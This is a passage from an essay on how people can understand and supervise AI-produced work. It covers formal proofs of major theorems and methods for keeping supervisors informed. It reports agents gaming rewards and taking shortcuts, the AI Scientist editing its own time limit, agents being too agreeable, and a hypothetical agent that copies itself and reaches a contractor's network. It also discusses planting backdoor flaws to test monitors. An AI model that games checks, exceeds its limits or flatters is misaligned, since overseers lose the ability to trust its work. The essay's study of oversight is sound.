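A person who knows the subject has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would soon be noticed, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be true and easy to prove.

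Suppose the engineer wants a formal proof that her payment program never charges a customer twice, and an agent writes this as "the bank never charges the same identifier twice". The faulty program adds a new random number to the identifier each time it sends a charge, so it satisfies that statement but can still charge the customer twice. The proof would be correct, but she would need to understand the program to see that it proved the wrong thing.

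A milder case came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper was about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume too much, as the engineer could on reading that all tests pass.

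The checked proof can also differ from the one people read. In September OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two and found that they did not correspond. This doesn't make the Lean proof less correct, but someone who studies the written proof to learn why the result holds may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

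### Whether a correct proof is enough

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are a means to that end. He pointed to the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians proved in 1976 with the help of a long computer calculation. He thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

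Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved major results about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay away, although plenty of interesting work remained. Thurston concluded that he had given them theorems without passing on his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his thinking, and that field grew.

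The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede take a similar view of the AI proofs in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that made it true and could share those ideas with others. They also value proof because a reader can in principle check it alone, without trusting anybody. Lean partly provides this independent check. A mathematician who runs a checker still supervises the proof indirectly, but career interests can't bias the checker's result, and anyone can run another checker.

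The opposing view is that a correct result is enough for most purposes. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". These all became unconditional once the hypothesis was proved, whether or not anyone understood the proof. Hales says that what matters to him is the reliability of mathematics in support of science and civilisation, which formal proofs increase.

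The two views differ mainly about what people will want to do next. Someone who only wants to use a theorem needs to know that it is true, but adapting the argument to a new problem requires understanding its ideas, just as changing a program requires more than passing tests. However, an AI model that found one proof might also find the next. If it can, mathematicians may still want to understand its proofs, but progress will no longer depend on their understanding.

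### Two proofs that people already had

AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following an exposition from 31 years earlier. Anthropic announced the proof on 4 September 2026, after 11 days of work. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he compiled its 13.4 million lines on a machine with 96 processor cores and that it passed. The proof covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but other people had already formalised the smaller ones.

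Buzzard thought the work taught mathematicians "essentially nothing" about the theorem. He had already been 99.9% sure of the proof, and many people could explain it. Mathematicians did learn how quickly AI could formalise thousands of pages.

He had £1 million in funding over five years to write his own formal proof, based on a more modern argument. Anthropic's announcement did not end that project, partly because he had also promised a document that would let people explore the modern proof. He guessed that Anthropic was unlikely to write one. Anthropic had produced a proof that a checker could certify, but the explanation for human readers still had to be written.

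The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because so few people had mastered its proof. A group describes a kind of symmetry, and simple groups are the building blocks of other groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists every finite simple group. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats trust and consensus as part of the classification's history. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that nobody had ever read the whole proof. Mathematicians declared it complete in 1983, but it still had a gap, which they closed in 2004 with a 1,221-page paper.

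In October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, released a formal version that is 43.1 million lines long. Its staff had directed dozens of agents for 24 days. Most of the mistakes they found in the literature were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 needed more attention. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends.

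*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains a theorem that classifies unbalanced groups. These groups are defined using involutions. An involution is an element that has no effect when applied twice, like a half-turn. The elements that commute with an involution t form a group of their own. This group has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, and so does the whole group. The whole group is unbalanced if, for some t, the first of these subgroups doesn't lie inside the second.

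A proof published in 1986 relied on a false assertion, though the theorem itself is true. According to 虎嗅网, the proof was by Walter, and a group called PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to the assertion. To repair the proof, Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and proved a new result, building on a theory Solomon developed in 1976. Axiom's accompanying paper explains the problem and how the new argument avoids it, so people had an explanation of this part of the proof as soon as the formal version came out.

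The mistake had gone unnoticed for 40 years in an article that experts could read. So human understanding doesn't guarantee that a proof is right, and here the agents' checking added to what people knew. But the repair drew on people who had helped to build the classification, just as Naur's group B could turn to the people who had written the compiler. Scientific American describes a 350-page overview of the proof by four experts, including Lyons and Solomon. We can't tell whether the agents would have managed the repair without that help, or whether anyone would have understood it if they had.

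People still have to trust the definitions behind the statement that Lean checked. Buzzard found that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of them, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. If the definition of a sporadic group mistakenly described another group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not rule out a definition so loose that it included groups that don't belong.

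### Two proofs that nobody had

The Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science, concerns large sets of rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says it is NP-hard to distinguish sets where some choice of values satisfies nearly all the rules from sets where every choice breaks nearly all of them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other difficult problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a formal version, on 6 October 2026. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, as a consequence, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. Someone working on one of those problems can use this result without reading the proof.

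According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. So an expert could see early on what was new. But on 18 October the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts. One researcher had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same, and predicted that people would write enlightening accounts of the proofs but would need time.

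A clearer text is worth having, especially if it takes only one request. But group B also had good documentation, and they still didn't gain the compiler's theory from it. A better test of understanding would be whether a reader of the new version can use the construction on a different problem.

More people have tried to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Primes become rarer among larger numbers in a pattern that mathematicians can predict on average, and the hypothesis says the actual primes never stray far from that pattern. It is usually stated in terms of the zeta function, a formula built from all the whole numbers. In this form, it states that every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

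On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so the new code didn't need to supply one. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the code proves that statement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a second, independently written checker finished checking all 1,484,729 declarations behind the result the same day.

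People could soon describe the outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps:

1. Take a certain sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. On arbitrarily late stretches of numbers, from Y to Y^(3/2), the remainder is never greater than x^(1/2+9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the remainder above that limit somewhere in such a stretch. So there are no zeros to the right.
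3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left with one on the right. So there are none on the left either.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x operations called theta lifts, along with much other modern number theory. Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well.

Explanations of the proof have progressed most on its easier steps. By 22 November, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page working guide, written with help from three AI tools, but it reduces the limit in the first step to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. The next day, Holtz (2026) published a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*,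 but its abstract states that the arithmetic bound is "*not* derived here".

Twelve days after the release, the published explanations showed how the hypothesis follows from the limit but did not fully explain why the limit holds. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as still saying on 24 November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Torres reports that Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. Twelve days is very little time for a proof of this size, so the slow start doesn't show that people can't understand the proof.

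AI models also write some of the explanations. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction for the public that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request. Such guides may help many people, but readers may also feel they understand more than they do, a risk Storey saw in AI-written explanations of code.

### Shortening a proof without explaining it

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a new version of the Riemann proof. According to Rubinstein, its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable edition has 300,000. The theorems were word for word the same, and six checkers accepted the compact edition.

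This might have surprised Naur. Claude and its human colleagues could rewrite a proof that hardly anyone understood and be sure they had broken nothing, whereas Carlini's agents kept breaking their compiler as they extended it. Lean checks everything a proof has to do, but Carlini's tests covered only part of what a compiler should do. With a complete test, people can change something safely without knowing why it works. However, Naur was mostly concerned with changes in a program's purpose, and the purpose of this proof stayed the same.

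Shortening also makes reading possible. With the assumptions behind the earlier estimates for code, which were ten words per line and 250 words a minute, the lengths come out as follows:

| Formal proof | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 28,700 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million | 11,300 hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | 8,900 hours |
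| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition | 300,000 | 200 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | 76,000 | 51 hours |

At this speed, the shortening cut the time needed to read the Lean code from more than five years of full-time reading to a little over a week. Nobody could follow Lean code that fast, so the real times would be much longer.

The proofs are also far shorter than the text produced in finding them. The Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, one person reading for 40 hours a week would need more than 3,000 years to read it all. Most of that text probably records failed attempts. Mathematicians have never read one another's discarded notes either, but a mathematician who has spent years on a problem has learned from their own failures which approaches don't work and why. Someone who receives only the finished proof has to find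 that out separately.

A longer proof isn't always easier to understand. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical language ran to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. A readable proof isn't always better, either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, an expert had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers had told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find.

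### Who will do the explaining

In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results, refereeing them and finding each result's "right proof rather than its first proof". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

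Understanding AI-produced mathematics takes trained people, and some of them may be leaving the field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, which preceded the Riemann proof.

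The survey measures what people expected during a few unsettling months, and those who were most worried may have been the most likely to reply. Opinion in the field is also divided. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard describes himself as extremely excited and compares many colleagues' reactions to the stages of grief. But if even a modest share of young mathematicians leave, the field could lose people faster than it absorbs new proofs. Thurston saw roughly this happen in the study of foliations, where the supply of theorems discouraged the people who might have understood them.

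### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. An experiment produces a measurement, and somebody has to judge whether it reflects what they care about. The agents that closed 97% of a performance gap at Anthropic knew exactly how people would score them, yet their method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The score was like a formal statement that is slightly too weak, but people had to try the method on larger models to discover the problem, because reading the score's definition carefully would not have revealed it.

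*When AI builds itself* also describes an Anthropic test of whether models can judge what to do next in research. The test used 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Several models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model's proposal was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test used only moments when people had chosen badly, it doesn't show that models choose better in general. This empirical work also had no equivalent of a proof checker, so the results depend on the opinion of a related model.

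People who know the question well can be better judges. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions that people had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first answered the questions rejected both results. Their own work made them much better placed than the reader of a report to see what was wrong. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else attempts their project. Still, the slanted write-ups in Epoch's test suggest that a less informed reader might have accepted the results.

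Some science, such as theoretical physics, falls between these experiments and mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The examiners had first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

This result is encouraging about people as well as the model, because the examiners could recognise that they had been mistaken. They knew where to look because their answers differed from the model's, and they could go over the work again because a typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. If the model and the examiners had made the same mistake, nothing would have prompted a second look. Such checks will also become rarer because the model's calculations are so cheap. They cost less than $3 each on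 average, so a physicist could order 250 for under $750 and then need up to a working year to redo them by hand.

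## Trials of ways to keep supervisors close to the work

A physicist who orders 250 calculations can't redo them all, but could redo a few, or slip in some with known mistakes to see whether anyone notices. Organisations have tried many such ways to keep supervisors close to work they no longer do themselves. Some restore part of a supervisor's lost understanding, while others only show how much is missing.

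### Managers on the wards

The simplest remedy is for managers to go and see the work themselves. Hewlett-Packard called this management by walking around, and Toyota has a similar practice. A manager who sees a problem where it happens should understand its causes better and be more eager to fix it than one who reads about it.

Tucker and Singer tested the idea in a randomised trial, reported in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2013). They randomly selected American hospitals to run an 18-month program starting in January 2005. Senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, each spent 30 minutes to two hours in the same ward or department, watching different people or processes. They also held an open meeting with staff about safety, then decided which problems to tackle and who would be responsible.

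Before and after the program, nurses rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 areas that took part and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas of other hospitals. After adjustment for differences such as hospital size and starting score, the program lowered ratings by 0.17 points. The effect was small, but hospitals in the United States and Britain had widely adopted such programs hoping for an improvement.

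Managers and staff identified an average of 19 problems in each area and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect the harm came from asking for people's concerns and then neglecting many of them. In one emergency department, the manager spent a whole safety meeting having staff rank their problems. The department solved none of them, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. Singer said in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that hospitals unwilling to commit to the practice should do something else, because asking about problems and then ignoring them creates "a negative spiral around safety culture".

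Ratings rose more where easy problems made up a larger share of those solved, by about 0.1 points for each extra ten percentage points. The article's text describes a much larger effect, but its tables don't support it. Solving the most serious problems made no measurable difference. Ratings also rose more where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems. These comparisons are weaker than the main trial because nobody assigned the approaches at random, and the one about easy problems covers only 24 areas.

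The trial did not measure what the managers learned. In one ward, a chief operating officer watched nurses prepare drugs in a room too small for two people and realised how awkward the job was. The hospital moved the work to a larger room, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. Elsewhere, nurses may have rated safety lower because they noticed more problems. One hospital's safety officer said the program had made staff more aware of them. The hospitals wouldn't share their incident records, so Tucker and Singer couldn't tell whether care had got worse.

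The engineer in charge of the payment program could similarly watch it take a payment while the bank connection fails. An agent won't be discouraged if she doesn't act on what she sees. But she will learn only about the cases she watches, and only if she knows enough to notice when something is odd.

### Bosses who could do the job

A manager who has done the work should get more out of a visit. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) draws on several surveys of workers, including a British one in which about 1,600 people were asked whether their supervisor could do their job if they were away. People who answered "very true" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction than otherwise similar people who answered "not true at all". That difference is nearly double the combined effect of being married and working in the public sector.

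Cheerful people may speak well of both their jobs and their bosses, so Artz and colleagues used American data that followed the same people over several years. Among workers who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, satisfaction still rose when they rated their supervisor as more competent. A permanently cheerful temperament can't explain this, but a passing good mood could. Artz and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors were not randomly assigned, and they call for trials in which they are.

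Job satisfaction is also a poor measure of oversight, because a supervisor who understands the work may please workers by giving sensible advice or annoy them by noticing their mistakes. The British survey also asked whether supervisors knew their own job well. When Artz and colleagues analyzed both answers together, satisfaction was about five times as strongly linked to this as to the supervisor's ability to step in and do the worker's job. So workers may care more about whether a boss is good at supervising than whether the boss could replace them.

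Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, comes closer to measuring results. She took the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties and checked whether their chief executives had trained as doctors. Hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale. In cancer care, doctors led 33 of the top 50 hospitals and 18 of the next 50. Araujo reports on a later analysis of 200 orthopaedic hospitals that found the same pattern.

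Goodall notes that the best hospitals may simply prefer to hire doctors as chief executives. The ranking also depends partly on doctors' opinions, and doctors may think more highly of hospitals run by other doctors. Most of the chief executives with medical training reported clinical experience, but Goodall had no consistent record of how much. So even if doctors make better leaders, her study can't show whether those who stopped practising long ago keep the advantage.

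Supervisors could keep their skill by continuing to do some of the work, as the engineer would if she wrote one feature in ten without agents. This would slow her down considerably. It would maintain her general ability to judge programs, but she would learn nothing from it about the nine features she didn't write. The aircraft-engine makers accepted a similar loss of efficiency when they kept engineers who understood the parts they bought from suppliers. A company could test whether the practice is worthwhile by randomly assigning some engineers to program without agents one day a week, then comparing how well they and their colleagues judge agents' work a year later.

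### Looking past the chain of command

Army commanders have long sent trusted observers to see what official reports leave out. Military writers call this a directed telescope, a term from Van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985). Griffin's *The Directed Telescope* (1985), a study for the US Army, traces the practice from Alexander the Great to the Second World War.

Napoleon relied on his commanders' regular reports but found that they lacked detail, rarely covered morale and were sometimes biased, so he sent aides to check. He ordered one aide to visit a corps and report on its infantry, artillery, supplies and hospitals, and on any rumours going around. Field Marshal Montgomery used six to eight young officers, mostly majors who had seen combat. They went to the front each day, asked commanders whatever they liked and reported to him in person, and he questioned them closely. Winston Churchill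 once listened to these reports for nearly two hours and considered them an invaluable check on the reports from the different headquarters.

Sending an observer to the front avoids much of the understanding lost in a long chain, because only one person stands between the commander and the front. The commander also chooses the question, whereas a report covers the questions its writer thought of. And if a unit doesn't know when an observer will arrive, it can't easily prepare to make a good impression, much as in Calvo and Wellisz's model of unpredictable checks.

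People in the chain may resent a supervisor who gathers information directly. General Patton's headquarters sent out patrols to gather information, and some officers suspected the patrols of spying for him. The suspicion usually faded once staff learned that the patrols had to get local approval before sending a message. But local staff could soften a message before approving it, so the patrols gained trust by giving up some independence. General Eisenhower valued the system but warned that careless use could damage relations between commanders at different levels.

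Seeing the details can also tempt a superior to take over. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes a professor of joint warfare who thinks modern technology gives generals "an unprecedented ability to meddle" in decisions several layers down. Subordinates who expect this have less reason to investigate for themselves, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

Griffin concludes that the benefits of using observers far outweigh the problems. His evidence can't really settle this, because he mostly describes famous, successful commanders and doesn't compare them with similar commanders who had no observers. He also reports that some aides abused their authority, and that some commanders failed in battle after accepting an observer's account without question.

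The engineer could use a directed telescope by picking one of the two concerns in her one-page report and tracing it back to the original discussion, the code change and the test. She would then understand that part of the program far better than she could from the report. She should avoid giving orders while she investigates, because if she tells a writing agent to change something, the orchestrating agent may not have been told why and may change it back. She could also send a separate agent to look, but Montgomery's majors were useful because they could judge what they saw. An agent that tends to miss the same problems as the reviewers would probably give her the same reassurance.

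### Planting faults

An organisation can estimate how much its reviewers usually miss by planting known faults in the work and counting how many they catch. A supervisor can't learn this just by going to look at the work. Pistillo and colleagues give two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process test samples, without knowing the correct results, alongside those of real patients.

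Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' activity. The companies would report the share of these flaws that both the monitors and the people missed. They would also plant bad proposals among the decisions reserved for people, such as whether to start a large training run, and count how often people rejected them. This second test would show whether people were using their authority or just signing off.

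The overall share of missed flaws can understate how well human reviewers perform, because some flaws never reach them. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 160, automatic filters pass 100 of those on, and people recognise 75. The company has missed 125, or 62.5%, but its reviewers caught three quarters of the flaws they saw. At Anthropic, where people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, the overall figure would be a very poor measure of the reviewers. To test them, the company would have to place some flaws directly among the transcripts they read.

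The test also needs a fair number of flaws. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their true success rate might be between about 68% and 99%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85–94%.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 75% of the planted faults in a batch of code, along with six real ones, the batch probably had about eight real faults, so about two remain. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, and often they won't be. Someone who didn't understand the payment program well enough to plant the fault with split orders would plant something simpler, such as the swapped plus and minus signs in the Rostock experiment, and the reviewers would look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate detection because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

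Someone has to design the planted faults, keep track of them and remove them, since a forgotten backdoor is a real vulnerability. The faults also take up reviewers' time. If five of the 50 transcripts that people read each week were fakes, a tenth of the reviews would go to them. Some of that time might be useful, because a reviewer who occasionally finds something is less likely to approve everything out of habit. But a planted-fault test mainly measures a lack of understanding, and reviewers learn from it only if they find out afterwards what they missed and why.

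### Explainers and quizzes

A company could also require people to show that they understand a change before they approve it. In July 2026 Geoffrey Litt, a software researcher, proposed using explainers, quizzes and small interactive models to help people understand what agents write. For the payment program, an agent might write an illustrated explanation of how a charge reaches the bank and ask the engineer five questions about it. It could also build a simple model of the program in which she cuts the connection and sees what happens to the customer's money.

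In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue in general for slowing people down in this way. They argue that people can step in effectively only if they already know what a system can do, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh therefore want agents to have deliberate points of friction where people can inspect and redirect the work. They accept that agents would lose much of their value if people had to review every action, so the difficulty is choosing where to put the friction.

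There is no direct evidence that explainers and quizzes improve oversight. The closest evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which the two people who questioned the assistant about its code scored high on the quiz. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember a text better after being tested on it than after rereading it, but being able to change a program takes more than remembering how it works.

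A badly designed quiz could also fail people who understand the code. The participants who used agents in Balepur and colleagues' study would have failed a quiz that asked them to recognise their own code, but passed one that asked them to predict the effect of a change.

If an agent writes the questions, it won't ask about anything it never considered, such as a customer splitting an order between two cards, and its answers may contain its own mistakes. The engineer can partly get around this by predicting what the program will do and then running it. She might predict that the bank will accept both halves of a split order, try it on the bank's test system and see the second charge disappear. Either she or the program is wrong, and she will learn something by finding out which. The toy version is less reliable for this, because an agent that misunderstood the bank would build the same misunderstanding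 into the toy.

A quiz on its own mostly reveals what someone doesn't know. An explainer can supply the missing knowledge but, as Storey warned, can also leave readers overconfident, so the two work better together. If an explainer and quiz take 15 minutes per change, an engineer who approves four changes a week spends an hour on them, and one who approves 20 spends five hours. The engineer with 20 changes would soon be tempted to have an agent answer the questions, so it may be wiser to keep quizzes for changes to the design or to anything that moves money.

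### Reading a few cases from start to finish

The engineer could instead pick a few cases at random and read the full record of each, including the original request, the instructions that agents gave one another, the failed attempts, the reviews and the final code. Random choice matters because it can include cases that monitors would not flag. If all the agents and monitors rely on the same mistaken assumption, the cases it affects will look ordinary.

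Complete records can show problems that results don't. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, agents sometimes appeared to finish a scientific task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh also describe the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the final result might never learn that the experiments had run over the limit.

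Close reading is a slow way to find rare faults. If 1% of cases are faulty, the probability that n random cases are all sound is 0.99^n. This falls below 0.05 at n = 299, so a reader needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty case. At an hour per case, that is more than seven weeks of full-time reading. If she would notice only half of the faults she sees, she needs about twice as many cases to have the same chance of noticing one.

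| Share of cases that are faulty | Cases to read if she recognises every fault | If she recognises half | If she recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

A small sample is much better at revealing common habits than rare ones. If agents leave untested cases out of 30% of their reports, a random sample of ten complete cases has a 97% chance of including at least one such report. The engineer can also read more of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, as long as she still picks some cases at random.

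She may gain more from understanding the program than from finding faults. If she reads one case a week, in a year she has only a 41% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of cases. But she will have followed 52 payments through the program and seen how its parts fit together, which she could not have learned from a pass rate. Naur would probably have wanted her to make some of the changes herself as well, since reading was not enough for group B. What she finds also depends on her skill. If, after years of directing agents, she recognises only one in five of the faults she sees instead of all of them, she will need to read five times as many cases to have the same chance of noticing one, and the cases won't show her that her skill has declined.

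## How far AI agents resemble an organisation's staff

The engineer can read the full record of a case because AI agents leave one. Few managers could do this with people, who settle things in informal conversation and rarely write down their reasoning. This difference bears on the fourth premise, that teams of AI agents resemble organisations in the ways that matter for supervision. Agents also differ from staff in other ways, some of which make supervision harder.

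### Records, reruns and explanations

Software can log every message an agent sends and every command it runs, but people may not be able to read it all. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, count it as a failure if a system produces "a million machine-readable justifications no human can read", even if every one is correct. An engineer can search a log instead of reading it, but only for things she has thought of. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), even an observer who could see the internal computations in which a language model holds information couldn't reliably infer what the agent intends.

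A supervisor can also have several agents do the same task at once, which would be expensive with people. Schneier and Sanders describe a Microsoft system in which up to five teams of agents raced to finish the same task. The system was about twice as fast as a single team and just as effective, at about twice the computing cost. The supervisor could compare the agents' attempts and look more closely wherever they differ.

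*Management as AI superpower*, an essay by a business school professor, calculates when trying an AI agent first saves time. In the tests it uses, a task took human experts seven hours on average, and checking an AI model's attempt took one. Expert judges rated the best models' work at least as good as a person's 72% of the time. Someone who redoes the failures therefore spends an hour checking and an average of two hours redoing, plus the time to write the request. The essay estimates that this saves three hours per task. But someone who couldn't tell good work from bad would seem to save more time, because she would never redo anything.

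Agents will also explain their work at any hour, however many questions they are asked. The explanation may not match what produced the work, but rerunning the task is one way to test it. Baum and colleagues use a definition from philosophy, under which a system responds to a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. Suppose an agent says it limited the payment program to three attempts because the bank blocks shops that try more often. The engineer can remove the bank's rule from the instructions and run the task several more times with fresh agents. If they still choose three, the rule probably wasn't the reason. She couldn't do this with an employee, who would remember the first attempt.

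Agents have no careers to protect, which removes a major motive for slanting reports. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But developers train agents by rewarding results that score well, and an agent may learn to score well in ways its developers didn't intend. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to resolve customers' requests quickly but closes them unresolved. Tomašev and colleagues also say that agents can be reluctant to challenge an instruction because training has made them too eager to please. A junior employee may also keep quiet in front of a senior one, but a manager who was once junior knows what that is like. She has no such experience to help her guess when an agent is just being agreeable.

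### Copies, speed and deterrence

Copies of an agent share its faults, so adding more copies as reviewers may add few independent opinions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) extends this concern to whole economies, because many firms may use copies of the same agent. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in their payment programs. If the faults are independent, usually between four and sixteen shops are affected. If the shops all use one agent with one possible fault, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all are. The average is ten shops in both cases, but banks could deal with ten failures much more easily than with a thousand. But once somebody finds the shared fault, the developer may be able to correct it everywhere.

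Speed is harder to offset. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists, as one of the dangers, that agents may overload their supervisors before anyone can intervene. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) observes that the usual way of developing software is based on a programmer writing a few hundred lines a day, and asks what else breaks when that becomes 2,000. Supervisors also lose a useful clue, because thorough tests and good documentation no longer suggest that somebody took care over a program. Willison can now produce both in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking whether the program is any good.

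The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an AI agent as it might a person. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the law encourages loyalty by making people who act for others liable if they put their own interests first. For example, a human agent is forbidden to profit secretly at a client's expense. An AI shopping agent that favours certain sellers on its platform's instructions seems to escape this rule, and whether the platform is liable is unsettled.

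It may not even be clear which agent to punish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can find out which one approved the change.

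Arbel and colleagues nevertheless think the law could deter AI agents. They propose a kind of corporation that people own and AI agents run, with its own money and computing power. Agents that need those resources to achieve their goals would have reason to avoid fines and to keep out agents with different goals. The proposal is untested, and it depends on agents planning ahead for their own goals, which supervisors might not want. It would also add a layer of delegation, because the human owner would supervise most of the agents through an AI manager.

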